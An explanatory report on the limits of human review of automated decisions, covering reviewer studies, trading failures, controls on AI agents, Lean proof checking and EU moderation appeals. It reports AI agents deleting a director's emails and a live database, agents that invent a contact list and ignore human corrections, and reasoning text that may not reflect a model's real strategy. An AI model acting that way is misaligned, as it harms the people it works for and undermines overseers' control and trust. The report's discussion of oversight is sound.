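People do sometimes improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone was 71% accurate, better than the average person, yet people working with it did better still. The paper links success to drawing out information and checking for errors rather than passively adopting the AI's answers. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has much less opportunity to work this way.

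Another objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. In the few studies with such feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do better, especially when people also saw the AI's explanations. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may have caused the difference. But the criticism is fair, because a professional reviewer may handle thousands of cases and could learn where a system tends to fail, although many never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

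The meta-analyses show that an organisation should not assume that giving a person the final say improves accuracy, and it needs stronger evidence for this as the AI improves. Some reviewers may still be useful even when the AI is better on average.

### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Planted errors have the best experimental support. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the images. Adding 50 images with a known T and giving immediate feedback made the students better at finding the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and feedback was not essential. Planted errors should therefore help reviewers catch familiar mistakes, but they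 may do little for kinds of failure nobody has thought to plant.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In the example of a million decisions, raising the wrongful override rate from 1% to 2% adds another 9,800 errors, and the catch rate would have to rise by 49 percentage points to offset them. Making reviewers more suspicious is worthwhile where missed errors do much more harm than wrongful overrides, as in cancer screening, but it could easily backfire in routine decisions.

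Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that feedback on ordinary cases helps people learn when to rely on an AI, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect worse. If the machine is nearly always right, a reviewer who hears the outcome each time mostly learns to expect no errors. Concentrating feedback on errors, planted or real, may work better, but this has not been tested in AI review.

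Asking for an independent first judgment failed in the heart-sound trial, but the first judgments were useful, and the harm came when participants could revise them. An organisation could record the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's, and send disagreements to someone else. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is well known to outperform either alone. The drawback is that the reviewer has to work through every case from the beginning.

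Adding a second reviewer is a common safeguard, but studies of paired searchers disagree about whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect. A majority vote can make things worse when most people miss the error. If three reviewers each independently miss 55% of errors, a majority vote misses 57%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* found a case of this among labellers when only 10% of the items were targets.

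The evidence for accountability is weak. A study cited by Becker and colleagues found that filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left intact the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Rewards did somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Knowing the risks does not seem to be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. The aware developers may have been heavier users who had seen more go wrong.

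Workload caps make sense, but none of these experiments randomly assigned reviewers to lighter and heavier loads. For coding agents, the main way to reduce the load is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act without asking because it cannot reach anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this removed 84% of the requests in Claude Code. Reviewers may pay more attention to each request when there are fewer, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Users reject 39% of plans when an agent presents a whole plan for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it and not because it is dangerous.

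A sandbox also limits the damage from errors that the reviewer misses. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

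## What can review do when decisions are too fast or too opaque to check?

A person can prevent harm from a running system only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

This reaction-time test depends little on the size of the team. Suppose an alert reaches an engineer after one minute, and the engineer needs ten minutes to diagnose the fault and one more to switch the system off. Twelve minutes is fast enough if the fault does its damage over a day, but too slow if it does it in five minutes.

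An organisation can still respond faster or delay the harm. Better alerts shorten the time to notice a problem, and a stop switch that anyone on duty may use shortens the time to act. Making the system wait, or keeping its actions reversible, gives people more time to intervene. If these measures are not enough, software has to stop the system. Financial markets have tried most of these options.

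### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the sequence in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the algorithm sell more. The price of the contracts fell about 3% in four minutes.

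At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the stock market had no such mechanism and kept falling. More than 300 securities traded at prices down 60% or more, according to *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades. CME had an interest in crediting its own software, and one afternoon is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. If the pause worked, it did so by interrupting the spiral of selling, since nobody could have reviewed anything in five seconds.

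Other automatic stops seem to have made matters worse. Many high-frequency firms had systems that paused their own trading when prices moved sharply. These pauses protected the individual firms but together removed buyers from the market, and shares in some large companies briefly traded at a penny. Within two weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on circuit breakers, rules that pause trading in a stock once its price has moved too far. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* quotes a statement by Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, stressing that these would stop trading in a security on every venue at once.

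### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers act on the whole market. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule for individual brokers, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010). It requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order exceeds a pre-set credit or capital threshold or appears to be a mistake.

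Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had been subject to this rule for a year when its systems failed on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and old code there kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

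People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when volume was high. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace these. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code there too.

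Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its limit in under a second. If someone had needed only five minutes to notice, understand and stop the problem, about $740 million would still have built up. An automatic limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have been triggered after about 40 seconds.

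Knight had no such limit connected to its order system. It also had no procedure for halting the faulty router and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. A kill switch, a single control that cuts a system off from the market, lets staff stop the damage before they find the cause.

### From judging orders to setting limits

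Under the market access rule, people set the thresholds and software applies them to every order, so nobody has to read each one. Surveillance staff get reports immediately after each trade. At least once a year, the firm must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. People oversee the limits rather than the individual decisions, which they can do at their own pace.

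This kind of review can also be nominal. Knight's staff mostly listed the controls they had and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply, and did not notice the difference. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed little beyond that particular fault. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds firms without reasonable pre-trade limits, according to its *Market Access Rule*.

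Limits also stop only the failures that their designers had in mind. Knight capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders did. Tighter limits catch more faults but also block more legitimate trades. Halts have a drawback too, because nobody can tell what a share is worth while trading is suspended. Evidence from the London Stock Exchange suggests that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, though it does help to stop trouble spreading to other shares in a falling market.

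### Slowing AI agents down

AI agents can also act faster than anyone can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched, and a coding agent that deleted a company's live database.

Where harm accumulates, as spending does, a cap limits the damage:

largest loss = cap per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

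If an organisation can bear a loss of €3,000 and its staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop a faulty agent, it should limit the agent's spending to €100 a minute. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how many other agents an agent can start, and having a shutdown command that reaches all of them, because those agents may otherwise keep running after the one that started them has stopped.

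A spending cap would not have saved the database, because a single action can destroy a database. Actions like that need a delay, a way to undo them or a person's approval. A delay might keep files that an agent deletes recoverable for a week, so that even someone who checks once a day has time to object. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, or that the system has little confidence in. If requests exceed what reviewers can handle, the system has to slow down or pause less important agents until more reviewers are available. Approval fatigue is a good reason to keep requests rare, and to keep a backup even for approved actions.

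Reversing an action does not always undo the harm. Meta restored the No Kings account within hours, but the organisers had already lost it for the busiest part of their day of action. An error can also spread before anyone reverses it. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Deleting the file on the first day might have been enough to correct the error, but later someone would also have had to find and correct whatever the agents had stored in their memories.

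### When waiting does harm

A delay is worthwhile only if the errors it lets people catch would do more harm than the wait. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments, 1% of them go to the wrong person, and each mistake causes an unrecoverable loss of €5,000. If holding the payments for a day lets staff catch half of the ten mistakes, it saves €25,000, or €25 per payment. A company paying its suppliers would probably accept a day's delay for that saving. But the delay can easily do more than €25 worth of harm to someone who needs a benefit payment to buy food.

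In an emergency, waiting for human approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has tried out agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. If an engineer had to approve each move, customers would be cut off for longer. It makes more sense for engineers to decide in advance which moves the agents may make and to check afterwards that the moves worked.

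When both acting and waiting could do serious harm, an organisation can look for a provisional step that would do less damage if it were wrong. For example, a benefits agency that suspects an overpayment can keep paying while an official investigates. The agency may lose some money, but it can usually bear that more easily than the claimant could bear losing the payments.

### Hidden reasons

Giving reviewers more time does little to help them check opaque decisions. Decisions can be opaque in three ways, each needing a different remedy: the system's reasons may be hidden, the true outcome may never be known, or the reviewer may lack the skill to judge the work.

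Language models can write out their reasoning, but Reid and colleagues warn that the text does not always match the strategy the model acts on. They still consider written reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding an agent's decisions. When several agents work together, their reasoning is scattered across separate records. To test whether reviewers can follow it, Reid and colleagues suggest giving them completed tasks and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in.

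Reviewers can sometimes check an AI's decision without knowing its reasons. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording and judge it for themselves. Reasons matter more when the reviewer has no independent way to check the answer, or when the person affected is entitled to an explanation.

Early experiments cast doubt on the obvious remedy of making the system explain itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it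 was right or wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports better results with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer of its wrong answers. The explanation made little difference when it saved them little effort.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how 308 people used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation therefore seems most useful when it contains something the reviewer can check. Explanations may also work better when people get feedback, as in the studies that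 Berger and colleagues reanalysed in 2026.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a bank refuses a loan, no explanation can show whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a lender's system approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those approved default. The lender learns about those 400 mistakes, but not which of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid. A reviewer can reread the refused applicants' files and find a misread payslip. But if the reviewer disagrees with the system about a borderline refusal, no later outcome will show who was right.

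The lender could find out more by approving some refused applicants at random. If it lends to 200 of them and 170 repay, it can estimate that 85% of everyone it refused would have repaid, give or take five percentage points. That does not make 85% of the refusals wrong. If a default costs ten times what the lender earns from a repaid loan, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above about 91%. The experiment tests the lender's policy but does not show which of the other 1,800 people would have repaid.

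Random approval is unacceptable where a mistake could get someone killed. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues instead relied on some officials being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would detain, so their later conduct is on record. Researchers can apply an algorithm to the lenient judge's cases, have it select enough additional people to detain to match the strict judge's release rate, and compare the results with the strict judge's. This works only if the judges receive similar cases, and it provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

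Interventions can also hide what would have happened without them. If the police protect a woman whom a system rates at high risk of violence and nothing happens to her, either the protection worked or the rating was wrong. A reviewer cannot tell which from her case alone.

### Where checking is far cheaper than producing

Sometimes a right answer exists and the reviewer has all the information, but few people have the skill to judge the work. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* tells this story to explain why mathematicians want computers to check proofs.

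AI critics or debates between models might help a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the work, but in mathematics software can do the checking itself. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before under fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so hidden reasons are no longer a problem.

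The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff rewrote it in Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines, which would take a person about six years of eight-hour working days to read at one line a second. Nobody needs to read them, because Lean's kernel checked every step.

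The work also exposed mistakes that had survived decades of expert review. Most were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to work around a flawed published argument for one major component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Nine days later, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which applies the same method to a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

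As in trading, people set the standard and software applies it to every step, but people still have to check which theorem the software has proved. If someone defines a term wrongly, the kernel will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement at the end of its 13 million lines matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A mathematician can read that statement in seconds.

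Formal checking also changes who does the work of review. In 1908 a large cash prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, and somebody had to find the mistake in each one. A journal that required a Lean proof with every submission would leave that work to the author. It would not need to limit submissions to protect its referees from wrong proofs, although people would still have to decide which correct results were worth publishing.

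### Why speech rules and benefits law have no such checker

Before software could check a moderation decision as Lean checks a proof, someone would have to turn the post and the rule into formal statements, and that translation requires most of the judgment. A proof starts from axioms and definitions that everyone involved accepts, whereas a content moderator works with words such as "incitement" and "satire", whose meaning depends on the speaker, the audience and current events. In the Colombian cartoon case, the software correctly matched the user's image to one in Meta's bank, but a human had earlier made the mistake of adding that image to the bank.

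Benefits law has more definite rules, but the facts are often disputed. Whether someone is too ill to work may depend on conflicting medical reports and on how much an official believes the claimant's account. A court may later read the rule differently. Reid and colleagues draw a similar contrast between software, where programs can check much of the output, and law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it.

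Software can still check parts of a benefits decision, such as dates, missing documents and arithmetic. That would leave officials more time for the disputed facts, as long as nobody assumes a decision is right because its arithmetic is. Australia's Robodebt scheme often divided a person's annual income evenly across every fortnight. Software could have confirmed that the division was exact, but the debt would still have been false for someone who had worked for only half the year.

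## What do appeals against content moderation show?

No software can prove that a post broke a rule against incitement, so platforms rely heavily on the people affected to point out wrong decisions. In the European Union, these people have a legal right to complain, and platforms must publish how often complaints succeed.

### The route under the Digital Services Act

According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the statement of reasons a user receives must set out what the platform did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether software found the content or made the decision, and how the user can challenge it.

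Article 20 of the Digital Services Act then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Regulators had certified nine such bodies when Eder, Russo and colleagues wrote their review, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The platform pays the costs and must engage with the process in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision. Users can also go to court.

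### How often complaints succeed

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Until mid-2025, platforms reported figures on appeals in their own formats. The second half of 2025 is the first period covered by a standard template, which the European Commission describes in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Maynard added up the results for the largest platforms in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in that half-year and reversed their original moderation decisions, wholly or in part, in 39.1% of cases.

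| Service | Complaints decided, July to December 2025 | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without saying how they ended. If it rejected them all, the overall reversal rate would be 28%.

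The template has not made the reports fully reliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first standard reports of eight social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Small differences between platforms therefore mean little. Even the large gap between YouTube and TikTok does not show that YouTube makes fewer mistakes.

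### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Reversal rates can mislead because people appeal some kinds of decision far more often than others. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives removals, complaints and restored posts for each rule in the first half of 2025, so the rules can be compared. The percentages below are approximate because some complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed earlier.

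| Rule | Posts removed | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Share of removed posts restored on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

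Facebook's reversal rate on appeals was about eight times as high for its cybersecurity rule as for its rule on hateful conduct, yet it restored the same share of removed posts under both. The gap in reversal rates probably reflects who appealed rather than how well Facebook enforced each rule. Someone who spreads malicious links has little reason to appeal, so the few who do may mostly be innocent. Someone who loses a post for hateful conduct may object to the rule itself and appeal even if Facebook applied it correctly.

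The last column isn't an error rate either, because it leaves out wrongly removed posts whose users gave up. Some people will not think a deleted comment is worth the trouble, and others do not know what to argue. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, says in a legal complaint against TikTok that users often cannot tell why the platform suspended their account or removed their post, so they have little to say against the decision.

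The success rate also depends on what counts as a complaint. In the same half-year, Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people who had reported posts that it left up, and it removed 10% of those posts. Adding these complaints to those from people whose posts it had removed lowers the success rate from 35% to 23%. The EU template, as completed by the trading platform eToro (2025), has separate lines for restrictions that the platform reversed after a complaint and restrictions that it newly imposed after one. The template covers demotions, warning labels and payment limits as well as removals, so two platforms may be reporting on very different mixes of complaints.

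Finally, a platform can reverse a decision that was right when it was made. If a seller corrects a faulty listing and then complains, the platform may restore the listing and record a reversal. This might explain part of the 90% reversal rates at Google Shopping and SHEIN. It can't be true of all online shopping, though, since Facebook restored only 8% of the Marketplace listings that sellers complained about in the first half of 2025. Reviewers also make mistakes on appeal, both by upholding wrong decisions and by reversing right ones.

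### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Software made 93.8% of these decisions without human review, and TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. That implies about 2.5 million errors:

112 million × 93.8% ≈ 105 million automated removals

105 million × 2.4% ≈ 2.5 million wrong removals

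But if TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, about 7.1 million complaints succeeded, nearly three times the number of errors.

Human mistakes can explain only part of the gap. The 97.6% figure excludes the roughly 7 million removals that people decided, and TikTok's moderators would have had to get about two-thirds of those wrong to account for all 4.6 million missing errors.

Differences in scope probably explain more. The 112 million consists of videos, live streams, advertisements, product listings and comments, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. TikTok also suspends accounts and restricts content without removing it, for example by keeping a video out of its recommendations or limiting it to adults. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* counted 61 million items restricted under its community guidelines in that quarter, against 13 million removed.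 Successful complaints about restrictions or suspensions would add to the 7.1 million, but the restrictions and suspensions themselves would not be included in the 112 million.

The accuracy figure may also count wrongful removals as correct if nobody contests them. In 2023 TikTok defined its error rate as the share of videos and advertisements for which it had overturned the original decision, and it may still use that definition. The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes restrictions as well as removals. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4% for its automated decisions to remove or restrict videos and advertisements. It granted about 945,000 appeals in that quarter, equivalent to 7% of the content it had removed but 1.3% of everything it had removed or restricted. TikTok warns against comparing appeals directly with removals from the same quarter,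 because some appeals concern earlier decisions. The same caution applies to the 2025 figures, although a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to produce a threefold gap in a six-month total.

Changes in scope make it hard to tell whether TikTok is getting better or worse. For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy. In the next half-year, when TikTok first included comments, removals quadrupled and the reported error rate tripled to 2.4%. Users may not have noticed any change. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today's coverage of the August figures.

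TikTok's worldwide figures for videos offer a rough check on the 2.4% error rate it reported for automated decisions in the EU. It removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 9.0 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter it removed 175.3 million and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Over the half-year, it therefore reinstated 4.6% of the videos it removed, nearly double the EU error rate. The regions differ, and the worldwide figures include removals by people, but they cover only videos, so comments and restrictions can't explain the gap.

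None of this proves that the 97.6% figure is false. If all 7.1 million successful complaints had concerned the 112 million removals, and TikTok had been right to grant them, at least 6% of the removals would have been wrong. Finding the true figure would require knowing how many successful complaints were against automated removals, and auditing a sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

### Meta's "less than 0.1%"

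Meta claims in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter.

This figure is a share of everything posted, of which Meta removed less than 1%. The same report gives Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta says this means about one removal in ten was a mistake.

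Suppose people post 200 billion items, and Meta removes 1 billion of them, 100 million wrongly. The wrongful removals are 0.05% of all content but 10% of removals. If Meta instead removed 500 million items and got 20% of them wrong, it would still wrongly remove 100 million, or 0.05% of all content, even though each removal would be twice as likely to be a mistake. The 0.1% figure fairly describes how often an ordinary post is removed by mistake, but for someone whose post has just been removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that are mistakes, about 10%.

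Precision is more useful than a reversal rate because it covers removals that nobody appealed. It can also be used to estimate how many errors complaints correct. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,000 after complaints. If 10% of the removals were wrong, that is about 2.4 million errors, and complaints corrected at most about a third of them. The estimate is rough because the 10% comes from a later, worldwide precision figure, but it suggests that most wrongly removed posts are never restored through a complaint.

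A single figure can also hide large differences between groups. Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of what its software acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For ordinary content on Facebook, it gives separate rates for the EU's 24 official languages, and all are higher than 4.1%, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it also covers things other than posts, such as accounts. Facebook closed 109 million accounts in the EU in that half-year, nearly all automatically, and few of their owners appealed. Some of the variation between languages may come from how readily people complain, so an Italian post is not necessarily four times as likely as a Slovenian one to be wrongly removed. Meta still has good reason to audit its Italian and Maltese decisions first.

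An average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company's rate of mistakes stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug caused wrongful removals to more than double.

### What outside bodies find

When a platform decides a complaint, it judges its own work. Outside bodies do not have that conflict of interest and seem to reach very different conclusions. In the second half of 2025, they decided 7,770 disputes involving the largest platforms and, by Maynard's count, ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

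Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* helps to interpret that figure. The centre handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It asks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. To do that, it needs the platform to send the post or other content in dispute. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user by default. From April 2025 to March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions:

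| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

The centre ruled against platforms in 88% of cases when defaults are counted, and in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. It probably decided a large share of the disputes in Maynard's total. If platforms count defaults as defeats when they report to the Commission, the 85.5% reflects their failure to send content more than the quality of their moderation.

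Results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, show a smaller gap. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. User Rights staff co-wrote Eder and colleagues' review, and platforms pay fees to such bodies, which gives the bodies an interest in showing that users need them. The Commission reports the lowest rate, with outside bodies overturning platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

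The centre's 59% is not an error rate either. More than 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 decisions it reviewed were about posts that a platform had left up, and it disagreed with the platform in 63% of those. Over 1,000 of these disputes came from three civil society organisations that specialise in hate speech. Such organisations know the rules well and choose which posts to submit, often to build evidence of a wider problem, so their high success rate (68%) is expected.

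The centre agreed with platforms more often when users were challenging restrictions on themselves. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 content removals and about a third of the suspensions it could review, but it received the content for fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms may have sent content mainly when they expected to win or when they could find it, so the suspension result may not be typical. Still, independent reviewers disagreed with about half of the removals they examined, which shows that a platform's own judgment is unreliable in the cases people care enough to take this far.

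### Limits on appealing

Very few users take a rejected complaint to an outside body. They submitted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms had rejected. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms do too little to tell users that it exists, and it takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that some dispute settlement providers decide promptly while others do not respond for months.

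Users may also win an appeal without the platform acting on the decision. Eder and colleagues report that nearly 90% of User Rights' cases against TikTok ended with the content treated as the body recommended, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three civil society organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A default decision is particularly likely to frustrate the user, who wins without anyone having looked at the case.

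When people frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires platforms to warn them and then suspend the processing of their complaints for a reasonable time. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Platforms suspended only 438 people for filing unfounded reports about other people's content.

Some such limit is necessary because people who file many hopeless complaints take up time that reviewers could spend on everyone else's. But YouTube decided only 7 million complaints in that half-year. If each suspended person had filed just two, those complaints would make up more than 40% of the total. Either an extraordinary number of YouTube's users abuse the system, or YouTube sets a low bar for abuse, or it counts suspensions differently from other platforms. The risk is greatest for someone whose justified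 complaints were wrongly rejected by YouTube's reviewers, because after a few such mistakes that person can no longer get them corrected.

Users who can appeal may still be unable to explain themselves. In a preliminary finding, the European Commission said that Meta's appeals system does not comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it limits the explanations and evidence users can submit. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, summarises the case. If a post was satire or quoted someone else, the reviewer may need the author's explanation to recognise that. Without it, a second review of the same post is likely to repeat the first mistake.

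### Can people really supervise this many complaints?

The volume of complaints alone does not make human review impossible. At five minutes each, 45.3 million complaints in half a year would take about 3,800 full-time reviewers across all the platforms, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Checking every moderation decision for even one minute would take many times more staff.

Reviewers should also find errors easier to catch in complaints than in moderation decisions generally, because errors are much more common among the decisions users contest. Platforms themselves conclude that they should change about four in ten of these. Users also help reviewers by picking out the cases to check.

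TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025, down from 6,354 reported in October 2024, as it automated more of the work. If they had spent a fifth of their time on complaints, they would have had just under three minutes for each. That is enough time to watch a short video and check it against a clear rule, but not to work out whether a phrase in a regional dialect is a slur or a joke.

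It is harder to establish whether people read the complaints. In 2023 TikTok wrote only that appeals "may be sent to moderators". Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025, which either a well-staffed team or software could achieve. HateAid argues that highly uniform processing times at TikTok and X suggest that the platforms automate decisions on a large scale without labelling them as automated. This is indirect evidence, since a fixed internal deadline could also produce uniform times. High reversal rates do not prove human review either, because software that restored every second post would have a reversal rate of 50%.

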